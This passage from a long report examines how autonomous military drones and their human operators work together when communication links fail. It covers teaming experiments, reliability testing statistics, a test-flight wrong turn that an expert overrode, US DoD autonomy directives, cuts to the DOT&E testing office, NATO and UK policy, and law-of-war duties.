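A play could be useful after a link fails because everyone already knows its name, purpose and limits. If the operator loses contact just after calling "search the river", the drones are probably somewhere along the river. That prediction is less reliable if the agents can reassign vehicles or start another play automatically. An operator who changes the play just as the link fails has the generals' problem, since the operator can't be sure the order arrived. The capture-the-flag experiments and the description of IMPACT assume that the operator can communicate with the machines.

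### Teammates built on language models

Language models have largely removed the need for a message template like the one in Arizona. The largest recent experiments with these models have been in office work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports on 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Individuals with the assistant produced ideas about as good as those from pairs without it.

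That result supports the claim that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes to this kind of work. But the assistant only answered typed questions and had no separate job that the others depended on, so it was more like the photographer's reference manual than the pilot.

Harang Ju and Sinan Aral studied something closer to a team in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). More than 2,000 people made advertisements, each working with either another person or an AI agent that could send messages, edit text and create images. Pairs with an agent produced more per person and wrote better text, while human pairs produced better images. People also sent fewer purely social messages when their partner was an agent.

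Both experiments depended on a continuous connection to a model, and neither had a deadline as short as the time a drone takes to pass over a target. They are good evidence that people can work productively with software that handles ordinary language, but much weaker evidence that the software would anticipate what a navigator needs, or that the navigator could predict the software's behavior after losing contact with it.

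### Which experiments tested a lost link?

| Experiment | What played the agent | What happened to communication |
|---|---|---|
| Crews told that the pilot was software | A person | Researchers blocked some channels briefly, and most crews did not notice |
| Main Synthetic Teammate experiment | ACT-R software | The link worked, but the software fell silent in four missions by accident |
| 22 crews with planned failures | A trained person | Crews used working chat to solve the problems |
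| Coordination and calibration training | A trained person | Communication failures were among several equipment faults |
| Transparency, 2016 | Software that recommended plans | Good links assumed |
| Plays in capture the flag | Software that carried out plays | Good links assumed |
| Office work, 2025 | Language models | Good links assumed |

None of these experiments deliberately cut all contact with the agent and then measured how well people predicted its behaviour. Researchers could easily do this by stopping the chat at a random moment, asking the navigator where the drone will be in five minutes, and comparing the answer with the drone's actual position at that time.

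### Is "teammate" the right word?

Researchers disagree about whether any software should be called a teammate. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out demanding requirements in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004). Members of a team must agree, at least tacitly, to work together and repair misunderstandings. They must be able to predict each other's actions and redirect each other's work. They must also maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share.

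Klein and his co-authors presented these as challenges that agents had not yet met. They also noticed that the challenges conflict, because an agent that adapts to its partner may become harder for that partner to predict. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, a 2023 survey of researchers, calls the ability of people and agents to predict each other "interpredictability". In the Arizona experiments, people had practised with the agent, which gave them some basis for predicting it, but the agent had little information about people's tasks to help it predict what they would do.

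Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass rejected the comparison with human teams more firmly in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007). They argued that robots lack a sense of self and the kind of mental models that people use to understand each other. People may therefore come to distrust robots and reject them as teammates. Groom and Nass recommended that designers consider other ways to organise people and robots.

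The Arizona results support only part of this argument. The software failed to anticipate its teammates' needs, as Groom and Nass would have predicted, but its crews matched the novices' crews on team score, and people who thought their pilot was a computer liked it more. Acceptance may also depend on how designers present the agent. One paper states its experimental finding in its title, *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*.

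Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the word "teammate." In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that calling a computer a teammate encourages designers to imitate people instead of building powerful tools that do what people cannot. He also worries that the word obscures human responsibility. The experiment on rank and blame illustrates this concern, since its introduction calls for policies on shared accountability when a team of people and agents fails, whereas Shneiderman would keep the accountability with people.

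Some research that uses the word "teammate" seems to support his point. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants monitor four agents that detect objects and, in some conditions, label them as friendly, neutral or enemy. Participants can correct the labels, so the arrangement looks more like a supervisor checking work than a team of equals.

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues focus on how people and machines depend on each other's work, and argue that a machine need not resemble a person to take part. They advise designers to list these dependencies and then ask what each side needs to observe, predict and direct. Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich worked on both this paper and the 2004 one, so the newer approach develops the earlier requirements more than it contradicts them.

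Johnson's team used this method to win DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition held in simulation that restricted the data passing between operators and robots. The result is encouraging for work over poor links, but the teams also differed in skill and software, so the win does not show how much the method helped.

### Two silent wingmen

These views lead to different advice in the following case. A pilot leads a flight of three unarmed aircraft photographing a flooded valley. Another pilot flies the second aircraft, and an agent flies the third. They have agreed to meet at point A at 10:40, or at point B if A is unusable. At 10:20 all their links fail. At 10:30 the leader sees a thunderstorm forming over A.

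Suppose the leader thinks there is an 80% chance that the human wingman will also see the storm and go to B. The agent's software treats A as usable until a message closes it, and no message can arrive, so the agent will fly to A. If the leader knows this rule, she might be 95% sure that it will go there, leaving 5% for a crash or a fault. She can predict the agent's choice more reliably than the wingman's, even though the agent's choice is worse.

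Now suppose engineers let the agent judge the weather for itself. It will choose more sensibly, but the leader does not know how bad a storm has to be before the agent goes elsewhere. If she puts the chance of B at 60%, her best guess is right less often than before. This is the conflict between adapting and being predictable that Klein and his co-authors described.

Their other requirements are hard to meet without communications, even for people. The leader cannot redirect either wingman. The three stop adding to their common ground at 10:20, and after that each may see different things. The human wingman has promised to try to rejoin and will probably keep looking for a way, while the agent has only the rejoining rules its designers gave it. Their list explains well what the flight has lost, but most of what it requires has to be in place before take-off.

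The leader predicts the human wingman partly by imagining herself in his seat. If she does the same for the original agent, she will expect it to avoid the storm and will look for it at B. Groom and Nass warn against this mistake. Their argument is less convincing if she has learned the agent's actual rule, because she can then predict what it will do even if it doesn't have a humanlike mind.

Shneiderman's approach would make that easier. If the aircraft is a tool, the leader should be able to look up a short, accurate statement of what it does when its link fails. This works very well for the agent with the fixed rule, but less well for the agent that judges the weather, because no short statement covers every storm. Shneiderman also favours live displays and controls. The leader can't use these while the link is down, though a recording could help investigators later.

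Johnson and his co-authors would first ask why the leader needs to know where the agent will go. If she only wants its photographs, she can let it fly to A and collect them later. If all three aircraft must return together, she depends on its choice, and the designers should have made that choice easier to predict, for example by giving all three the same test before take-off, such as "go to B if cloud covers A at 10:30". The agent could then respond to the weather, and she wouldn't have to guess how it judges a storm.

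This is the most useful of the four pieces of advice for designing the flight, whether or not anyone calls the agent a teammate. But it depends on the designers anticipating storms and on the aircraft detecting the same weather. If a ridge hides the cloud from the agent, it will apply the shared test correctly and still fly to A.

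## How can a system that is meant to improvise be tested?

Testers normally write down what a machine should do and then check whether it does it. This works for a drone that flies home when its link fails, because its designers chose that response. But people want an agent to come up with responses that nobody chose in advance. A survey drone that leaves its planned route may have detected a helicopter or misread its map. An operator with a working link can look up the agent's reasons or order it back. Without a link, the operator may not learn that the drone left its route until it comes home.

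A drone that misreads its map may still avoid a collision by luck, and a tester who looks only at the outcome will count the flight as a success. Testers therefore need a record of what the drone detected and which options it compared, as well as its flight path.

### More situations than flights

Suppose ten conditions affect the drone, such as wind, light, battery charge and the strength of jamming, and each has four settings. That makes 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. At 33 minutes a flight, one drone flying without a break would need about 66 years to try them all, even if no condition changed during a flight.

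Testers can save most of that time by running only a few dozen flights, chosen so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. This method should expose a fault that appears whenever fog and jamming coincide, but it can miss a fault that also requires a low battery.

Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, said the service had no way to verify and validate "highly adaptable, highly autonomous systems", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He would have spent extra research money on that problem first. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons in realistic conditions, still considers live tests across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible", and its *2025 Annual Report* presents simulation as a way to cover more of those scenarios.

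### What a clean record proves

Even without trying everything, testers can put a limit on how often an agent is likely to fail. The calculation is the one for successful demonstrations, applied to failures. If p is the failure rate, the chance of n independent flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives the limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

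The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. The approximation is rough for ten flights and very good for 100 or more.

| Flights without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At four hours a flight, 30,000 flights would take 120,000 hours. If the agent failed once, testers would need about 47,000 flights to support the same limit.

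A limit as strict as one failure in 10,000 flights is reasonable. The US Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, as Stassis reported in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (2026). If each flew 200 times a year, the fleet would make 100,000 flights, and even at that limit there would be ten failures a year. A test record of 300 flights without a failure could not rule out 1,000 failures a year.

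Engineers avoid this burden for physical parts by installing spares. If an aircraft needs only one of its two pumps, and each fails independently once in 100 flights, both will fail on the same flight only once in 10,000. A few hundred trials of each pump could then support the tighter limit. The second volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* explains in its appendix on testing that spares don't solve the problem for software, because two copies of a program contain the same logic error and fail at the same moment. Engineers must therefore rely on testing, which the appendix calls "intractable" for very tight limits.

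### Why the true failure rate may be higher

A simulator can run 30,000 flights quickly, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to simulated flights. Suppose the simulator is wrong about one real flight in 200, perhaps because it leaves out glare from wet ground. The agent could fail on all of those flights and still have a perfect simulated record, so its real failure rate could be 50 times the limit. Also, if the software always gives the same output for the same input, running one scenario 30,000 times amounts to a single trial.

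Software updates also weaken the limit, because the earlier flights tested a different program. In *An Argument for Agile Autonomy in Airpower*, Heinitz, a retired Air Force officer, wants combat aircraft to get small improvements as often as every day. He suggests that autonomy could spare pilots from relearning each new version. But if a squadron flies ten times a day and changes the software every night, each version collects at most ten clean flights, so its failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

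Flights made before an update still provide some evidence about the updated program if engineers can show that most of it is unchanged. This is harder to show for a learned model, since retraining can change any of its responses. Repairs raise the same problem, because an agent that fails on its 20,000th flight will get new software that has not yet flown.

An enemy can weaken the limit further. The calculation assumes that real missions resemble the trials, but an enemy looks for situations in which the agent fails and creates more of them. Suppose an agent mistakes a certain pattern of painted stripes for a runway, and the pattern appears on one flight in 10,000. If the enemy discovers this and paints the stripes wherever the drones fly, the failure rate there could approach 100%.

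### A wrong turn on a first flight

Test flights of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft show how these problems look to the person in charge. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests that October (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). A year later, an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A in the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*), but that test needed a working communications link.

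Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first member of the Air Force to operate one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A, an experience he describes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026). In autumn 2025 his job was to take over from the agent if necessary. He writes that a single keystroke changed him from a pilot into something like a dog handler.

The first time the autonomy software flew on one of these aircraft, it had to hold an altitude and airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area marked on a map. A human pilot or an ordinary autopilot with fixed rules could do this easily. The team kept an expert on call in case the software did something unexpected. When it made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, the expert commanded the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn, which could have caused a mid-air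 collision.

The episode shows that an agent can fail at a task that older autopilots do routinely. Search doesn't explain why the agent turned the wrong way, and a single turn isn't enough to show how often it errs. The episode also depended on a working link, a pilot with nothing else to do, and an expert to consult, any of which a combat mission may lack.

### Rating tasks by how hard they are for the agent

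Search proposes that the Air Force write an "agent manual" for supervising agents in any type of aircraft. The manual would rate tasks by their difficulty for the agent, which can differ greatly from their difficulty for a person. A pilot with 20 years of supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to switch to bombing missions in a B-2. An agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape.

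His example is a routine patrol in which one corner of the area becomes unavailable. A person would barely notice the change, but an agent has many new routes to choose from and might cut across the corner to cover more ground. He writes that correcting this now would take a change at Air Force level or an amendment to one aircraft's manual, if anyone corrected it at all. A shared manual would let operators diagnose the behaviour in common terms and pass the solution to every fleet.

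The manual would express risk as a probability, and simulators would help produce a "heatmap" of the agent's reliability at each task. Search admits that this will be difficult. Under the 3/n limit, testers would need 300 clean trials per cell to keep the possible failure rate in each below about 1%. A map of ten tasks in five sets of conditions has 50 cells, so they would need 15,000 trials in all, and might have to repeat many of them after an update. Search also warns that sensor data may be better in training than in combat, and that even ten thousand years of perfect training data cannot protect an agent from a bug in its latest update.

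The rating would also depend on how much attention the operator can spare. Search estimates that a person could manage one drone when landing it with a joystick, but perhaps hundreds on fixed patrols. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one command every five minutes. If a task needs more commands than the operator can give, the manual should give it a higher difficulty rating. An operator whose link has failed can give none, so by the same reasoning, any task that relies on commands would get the highest difficulty rating when communications are down.

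Search rejects three alternatives. He opposes having senior leaders tell units how to use the aircraft because he thinks the people who fight should decide what is valuable. Advising crews in aircraft manuals to "expect the unexpected" is too vague to help. He also opposes amending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons because he considers it the wrong place for such detail.

### Should an operator stop a surprise?

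Aircrews have traditionally handled surprising behaviour by assuming a malfunction and correcting it, or by following a ranked list of limits. Search argues that operators who keep doing this will discard the improvisation that makes an agent worth buying. He writes that if the Air Force won't allow agents any latitude, it should buy more missiles and remotely controlled drones instead.

His best evidence counts against his argument, because the surprise he describes was an error and he was right to stop it. The crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after takeoff in April 2026 also supports the older habit, since it involved a fault and no hidden skill that an open-minded operator could have found. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the maker blamed the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot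 Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president traced the fault to a newly designed autopilot. Flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes.

Whether to override a surprise depends on what is at stake as well as on how often surprises turn out to be faults. Let q be the probability that a surprise is a fault, C the cost of letting a fault continue, and B the benefit lost by stopping a good move. The operator should override when

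q × C > (1 − q) × B

Suppose reviewers examine 50 surprises from test flights and judge 40 sensible and ten faulty, so q is 0.2. On a test range, the loss from stopping a sensible move is small, say 1 point, and the loss from a collision is 20. The expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points from waiting and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from overriding, so the pilot should override even though the agent is right four times in five. In combat, a sensible surprise might save a fighter, which raises B to perhaps 10. The expected loss from overriding would then be 8 points, compared with 4 from waiting, so the pilot should not override. Search can therefore have been right to intervene in the test and still be right about combat.

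Without a link, the operator has to make this choice before take-off by deciding how much freedom to give the agent. The value of q also has to come from comparable conditions. If all 50 surprises occurred with good satellite navigation, they are weak evidence about surprises under jamming.

The same measurements are the best basis for trust. The U.S. Air Force volume plots trust against reliability and distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate combinations. Showing operators an agent's reasons can help them judge it, but only a record of results can show whether their confidence is justified. If an agent has completed 20 flights without a link and without a failure, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, so those flights don't justify an operator being 99% sure that the next one will succeed.

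One way to build a longer record is to accept more crashes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends broader test-safety rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems because their risk to human life differs from that of crewed systems. The April crash destroyed an aircraft but injured nobody. The CNAS argument is weaker for flights near towns or crewed aircraft.

### Proof and its limits

Mathematical proof can cover every situation, including those never tested in flight. In formal verification, engineers describe a system and a requirement mathematically, then prove that the system always meets the requirement. For example, they could prove that the survey drone's 60 m stopping margin is enough at every permitted speed and angle, provided that the drone reacts and slows down as quickly as specified.

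The proof no longer applies if one of its assumptions is false, for example because a strong tailwind weakens the braking. Engineers can connect proofs about separate parts with "assume-guarantee contracts", which make such assumptions explicit. The navigation software might guarantee a position error below 10 m as long as it receives satellite signals. The planner might guarantee that the drone stays inside its area as long as the position error is below 10 m. If jamming blocks the satellite signals, neither guarantee applies.

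A proof also covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. For example, a drone that never leaves the ground meets the requirement "stay inside the area" without carrying out its mission. The U.S. Air Force appendix calls for richer ways to state requirements, including mission goals, and adds that flexibility makes proof harder. For a drone that can change tasks, engineers need models of its sensors and of how its actions affect a changing environment, and if it learns, they also need a model of the learning.

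It is often hard to prove that a neural network will always behave correctly, but engineers can sometimes prove limits on its outputs, such as a maximum angle of bank. A bank limit would not have prevented the turn that Search stopped, because an aircraft can turn gently in the wrong direction. A runtime monitor can enforce a geographic boundary during flight if its map and position data are correct.

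Since no method is enough alone, the appendix recommends combining them in an "assurance case", a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. For the survey drone, the claim might be that it will stay out of closed areas after losing its link. Flight tests could provide evidence about its navigation, a proof about its braking, and records about whether it loaded the latest map. The appendix warns that interactions between systems can produce surprises with no identifiable root cause, and testers can add these to the assurance case as they discover them. But a manufacturer could add an explanation for each surprise and never change its conclusion, so someone independent has to read the argument critically.

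### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon issued new rules for such tests shortly before it cut the office that wrote them. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) contains the rules, which cover operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and took effect in December 2024. Two guidebooks followed in 2025 on developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being developed. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) is dated February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) is dated September.

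In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said the office had redundant functions and the cuts would save $300 million a year. Its main outside source of analysis, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), received notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

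The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The rows of one table in the report add up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 before the cut, so the table may leave some posts out. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, although some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled by the Pentagon. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for new weapons.

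Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise and named electronic warfare as one of the gaps. Electronic warfare includes jamming, so this gap matters for machines that must work without communications. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it identified no weapon that had. Former officials interviewed for Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the armed services do the testing themselves.

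In a separate review in December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test repeatedly during development and use "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of particular machines. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Testing each new version would suit software that changes often, but the Pentagon would need enough testers to keep up.

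By August 2026 DOT&E had removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view, and readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open them. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile the weaknesses of US forces from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That risk is plausible, since a list of the conditions in which an agent fails would be very useful to an enemy. But the law requires the office to publish the reports, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to explain the removal. While the reports stay closed, outsiders have to judge these aircraft mainly by what the Air Force and the manufacturers announce.

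## What do the rules require when the link to the operator is lost?

No treaty sets out what an armed machine must do when it loses contact with its operator. The United States had a specific rule from 2012 until 2023, when the Pentagon replaced it with more general requirements. The law of war still applies when the link is lost, but its duties fall on people, and some are hard to carry out without communicating with the machine.

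### The 2012 rule

The U.S. Department of Defense's original directive, issued in November 2012, addressed lost communications in one sentence. It covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, mounted on uncrewed vehicles. Engineers had to design such a weapon so that, if communications were degraded or lost, it could engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected.

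If jamming cut the link after a drone's operator had marked one truck in a convoy, this rule still allowed the drone to attack that truck. The drone could not switch to the truck behind, even if the first disappeared into a tunnel. The rule did not require the drone to break off its attack, and it set no limit on how long the operator's choice remained valid.

The rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so it did not forbid autonomous ones. A weapon had to meet it to go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. An armed service could still propose a drone that would find new targets after losing its link, but it had to submit the drone as an autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, had to approve it before formal development and again before troops received it.

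### What replaced it in 2023

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not contain that sentence, but two other requirements partly serve the same purpose.

A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone that normally waits for an operator but chooses its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs the review. The requirement is broader than the 2012 rule because it also covers weapons on crewed aircraft and modes that start for reasons other than lost communications.

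The directive also requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version had a similar requirement but mentioned only time. A weapon without a link can't get further input, so it must end the attack if it can't finish within those limits. If a commander allows 20 minutes for an attack, a jammed drone may continue at minute 15 but not at minute 21. With a working link, an operator could give it more time.

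The commander could equally allow 20 hours, because the directive sets no maximum. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure" and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But it defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Even without the missing sentence, the 2023 version requires top Pentagon officials to approve a drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails, as the 2012 version did. But the 2012 rule was easier to test, because an engineer could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything that nobody had selected. Under the 2023 version, engineers have to work out that test from more general requirements.

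Neither version covers the case where a selected target changes while the weapon is out of contact. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. He considers it uncertain whether the drones are allowed to hunt the tanks one by one.

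A tank moving at 30 km/h could be 10 km away after 20 minutes, so the formation could be anywhere within an area of about 314 square km. If the drones cannot tell these tanks from others of the same model, they are in effect hunting any tank of that model, as an autonomous weapon does under the directive. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify such cases.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The two versions exempt different weapons from senior review. "Supervised" here means that an operator can step in and stop the weapon.

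| Weapon | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle | Exempt if it met the rule on lost communications | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack | Exempt if it did not select people as targets | Exempt if it attacks only equipment, such as missiles or drones |
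| Supervised autonomous weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle | Needed review | Exempt if it attacks only equipment |
| Autonomous system using non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers | Exempt | Exempt |
| Other autonomous weapons | Needed review | Need review |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, depends heavily on communications. It allows an uncrewed boat to carry a gun that shoots down incoming drones by itself, as long as an operator supervises the gun from elsewhere. The directive defines supervision as the ability to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. Since jamming counts as a cause of failure, a gun that an operator can stop only over a jammable radio link arguably does not qualify. Designers could make the gun stop firing whenever the link fails, but jamming would then leave the boat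 defenceless.

For weapons that need review, officials must check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that testing covers realistic enemy action. The armed service must apply again if it substantially changes the weapon's software, missions or targets, or if the expected enemy countermeasures change. A weapon approved for use under light jamming may therefore need a new review before it faces heavy jamming.

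The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another part of the directive still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of weapons.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this process works. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody was developing a weapon that needed the review, or developers avoided designs that would need it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the revision, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular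 weapon.

Tan interprets the directive to mean that US forces do not currently have permission to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons. He knows of no report to the contrary, but he also knows of no direct Pentagon confirmation. He adds that some projects could eventually produce such weapons, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis.

### Does US policy require a human in the loop?

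Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this requirement without a person approving each attack. Many people believe otherwise, and Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, has publicly corrected them. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 directive. If every attack needed a person's approval, there would be no reason to have a procedure for approving autonomous weapons.

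A commander can exercise judgment by deciding whether, where and when to launch a weapon. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that such decisions matter more than manual control. In 2016 it told the United Nations that its standard for human judgment was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the surroundings. Tan lists other factors, including what the weapon does, how much time there is to act and how the weapon might fail.

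Under this approach, a captain who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea may have exercised enough judgment. The same captain would need to know far more before sending a drone to search a harbour town for two hours without a link. The standard applies to both cases but gives no way to measure how much judgment is enough, so it would be very difficult to show that a commander had broken it. Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control", though Tan considers that phrase equally ambiguous.

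### New doctrine and a presidential order in 2026

The targeting doctrine of April 2026, which describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, replaces a version from September 2024. The new doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, and the only public version dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the new one mainly from the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

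The doctrine's passage on "completely autonomous systems" gives the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries as reasons for adopting them. Lost communications would be another reason, but they would also prevent the human monitoring that the doctrine describes. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any.

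A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The statement does not specify which decisions are critical. The directive does not require the practice the official described, so the department could change it without breaking its own policy.

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new version of the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed schedule for revision.

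Two of the memorandum's requirements conflict when communications fail. Military AI must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as allowing both monitoring of a system's behaviour and correction when something goes wrong. Nobody can do this remotely without a link. But the government must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, which favours machines that keep working when an enemy jams them. An onboard monitor could satisfy both requirements if "controllable" includes control by other software, but the memorandum does not specify whether it does.

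In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline, questioning whether it allowed enough analysis of the danger to US troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking their own side, and worried that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents with weapons that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Jamming increases the risk of friendly fire because friendly units that move after a weapon loses contact cannot send it their new positions.

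The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 directive is the latest version whose treatment of lost links is known. The 2023 revision removed the 2012 sentence, but a new version could restore it. Congress may also act, as a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

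### British and NATO policy

Britain has moved away from the demanding 2017 definition that excluded almost every real weapon. In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set on the weapon before using it. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged it to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but it declined.

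British policy on lost links is therefore close to that of the United States. Both allow people to exercise their judgment before launch, and neither sets a general limit on how long a weapon may operate without contact. They differ mainly in procedure. The US directive names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and lists what they must check, whereas the British paper sets out principles that apply to all military AI. Outsiders also find it harder to judge whether Britain is keeping its promise about fully autonomous weapons, because the term has no agreed definition.

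NATO has no common rule on which autonomous weapons its members may build. In 2021 it adopted six principles for using AI, and it kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. One of them, "governability", calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US directive includes an almost identical principle. Neither text specifies whether a person has to be able to switch off the system remotely or whether the system may switch itself off, which is the only one of the two that would work after a link fails.

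### What the law of war requires

The main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Britain is a party to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the basic rules as binding custom and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". A careful reviewer would have to examine a drone that can attack with or without a link in both conditions. A reviewer who relied only on trials with working communications could miss the situation in which the drone is most likely to act alone.

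The Pentagon is trying to speed up some of these reviews. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of lawyers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials are also to grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Ten days may be enough to review a net gun or a familiar missile, but it is very little time for software whose behaviour depends on its surroundings. The memo does not change existing rules on how forces use counter-drone weapons.

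Even a weapon that passes its review can be used unlawfully, so the law also governs each attack.

**Distinction** means that attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objects. Whether a machine can do this depends on where it is as well as on its software. Suppose a drone is searching a road for military trucks, and its software recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 10% of civilian trucks for military ones. When the drone takes off, there are 20 military and 5 civilian trucks on the road. On average it would flag 18 military trucks and half a civilian one, so about 97% of the flagged trucks would be military.

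After jamming cuts the link, most of the military trucks leave and refugees arrive. There are now 2 military and 60 civilian trucks. The drone would flag an average of 1.8 military trucks and 6 civilian ones, so only about 23% of flagged trucks would be military. Using the drone here would now be indiscriminate, even though its software works as well as it did before. The commander may know about the refugees but have no way to update the drone.

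**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both can change during a flight. Destroying an ammunition truck on its way to a battle might justify some risk to a nearby house. If the battle ends while the drone is out of contact, destroying the truck is worth much less, and the same risk may be excessive. No agreed formula exists for weighing harm against advantage, and a commander who sends out a drone to search for targets has to make that judgment before anyone has found them.

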